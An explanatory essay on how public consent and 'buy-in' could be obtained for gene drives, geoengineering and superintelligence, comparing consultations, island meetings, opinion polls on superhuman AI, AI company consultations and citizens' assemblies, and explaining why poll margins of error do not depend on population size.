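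Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who co-wrote the mouse paper, has proposed a way to reduce the number of people who need to agree. MIT Media Lab's *Daisy Drives* describes a drive that spreads for a limited number of generations. Its parts form a chain. Part A carries the useful trait, part B makes A spread, and part C makes B spread. Nothing makes C spread, so it becomes rarer as the released animals breed with wild ones. Then B stops spreading, and finally A does.

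Most procedures take *N* as given and are designed to consult that many people. Esvelt's design reduces *N*, so that a community can decide about its own surroundings without deciding for anyone else. It only helps if the animals stay in the area and a local change is enough. Buchthal and colleagues think this is true of most proposed uses, with malaria mosquitoes a possible exception.

Their own project needs no gene drive. They want to protect people on the islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard from Lyme disease by releasing mice that inherit immunity to it, so that fewer ticks pick up the infection. In 2016, before designing the mice, they presented several options to about 30 people at a health board meeting on Nantucket and to about 100 at a library on Martha's Vineyard. Consulting islanders led the team to use only DNA from the same species of mouse if possible, which rules out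 a gene drive. Islanders also pointed out possible ecological effects that the scientists had missed.

This comes close to what Hansson asked for when he objected that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal. Still, 30 people who choose to attend a meeting can't represent an island with more than 10,000 residents, and no resident can opt out of living among the mice. Buchthal and colleagues therefore treat the final decision as a matter of "civic governance rather than informed consent".

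### The demand for public buy-in on AI

Nobody has proposed a version of superintelligence whose dangers would be confined to one place. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

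The first condition is about whether the risk is acceptable, and the second is about who may accept it. A system that every scientist considered safe would still need the public's support. But the statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a majority of Americans in a survey or a majority of the world's population in a vote.

The institute published a poll alongside it. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, according to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It recruited them by text message and from a panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. Respondents read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks".

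Of the respondents, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, 30% permanently and about 34% until someone proves that people can control it safely. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Asked separately, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used this to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% includes people who were unsure and people content with normal business development. The institute also has an interest in the result. In February 2026 it launched a national campaign for federal and state AI safety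 laws.

A university survey from October 2025 suggests that people's answers depend heavily on what they are asked. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 American adults about AI in general, giving examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. While 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, 49.5% disagreed, and about 61% supported research involving AI. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can welcome film recommendations and oppose superintelligence. But a company could quote the second survey to claim public support for work that the first suggests most people want to stop.

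Bryson Gillette also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth. People who want the technology slowed down may be happy to leave that decision to experts.

### What the companies asked

AI companies have run their own consultations. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", or list of principles, and trained a small model on it. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, had a modest effect on the company's products. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude models.

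The same year, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". The teams tested ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave, including what a chatbot should say about contested political questions. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions.

Neither exercise could have stopped a release, because the companies asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one, and were free to ignore the answers. The Saami Council had no formal veto either, but it could appeal to a launch company and a committee that could each refuse. Participants in the AI consultations had nobody comparable to appeal to.

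| Procedure | Who takes part | What they can decide | Effect of a larger *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus or Escazú consultation | Anyone likely to be affected | Nothing alone, but the government must consider their views | More people to inform, including foreigners under Aarhus |
| Indigenous consent | A people, through its representatives | Whether to accept a project, though states dispute how far this binds them | Works only for groups with their own institutions |
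| SCoPEx committee | Members appointed by Harvard | Whether to recommend a flight | Members represent a smaller share of those affected |
| Village or island meeting | Residents who attend | Whether to host a trial, and sometimes its design | Cannot authorise effects that spread elsewhere |
| Company consultation | People the company or its grantees recruit | Suggested rules for a product | Little, since the company chooses how many to ask |
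| Opinion poll | A sample | Nothing | Almost no effect on accuracy |

### Why a poll of 1,000 is enough, and what it is enough for

Suppose a pollster interviews *s* people at random, and a fraction *f* of the whole population holds some opinion. In 95% of such polls, the result will be within about

1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*s*)

of the true figure. With 1,000 interviews and opinion evenly divided, that is 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population isn't in the formula, because each interview is a random draw from the same mix of opinions, and removing 1,000 people from a large population hardly changes the mix. An exact calculation gives 3.097 points for a population of a million and 3.099 for eight billion. Size matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole. In a town of 2,000, the margin would be 2.2 points.

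The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, which is far harder to get from the world than from a town. No list of all eight billion people exists, and many people have no phone. The margin also doesn't cover the effect of wording. Bryson Gillette gives a margin of 2.2 points for its 2,000 interviews, but a different description of superhuman AI might have changed the answers by much more. Even if the poll is accurate about Americans, it isn't evidence of what the rest of the world thinks.

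Even a perfect poll would not authorise anything. A survey on the eve of an election may predict the result exactly, but the country still has to vote. Voters know that their votes will count, and they can campaign, put forward candidates and later remove the winners. In a poll, the pollster chooses the question, and anyone who isn't contacted can't take part. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a population of eight billion as for one of a million, but each person's chance of being asked falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8 million.

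Polls are still useful evidence. A developer can hardly claim the public's support when good surveys show opposition, and legislators can use polls to learn what their voters want.

A small random group can also have authority, as a jury does. Twelve people can convict a defendant because the law gives them that power and requires them to hear the evidence first, not because they are an accurate sample of opinion. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change before the UN talks in Glasgow, but the negotiators had no duty to follow their advice. A parliament could go further and let a citizens' assembly block the release of a dangerous AI model. The assembly's authority would come from the parliament and extend only to the people the parliament represents.
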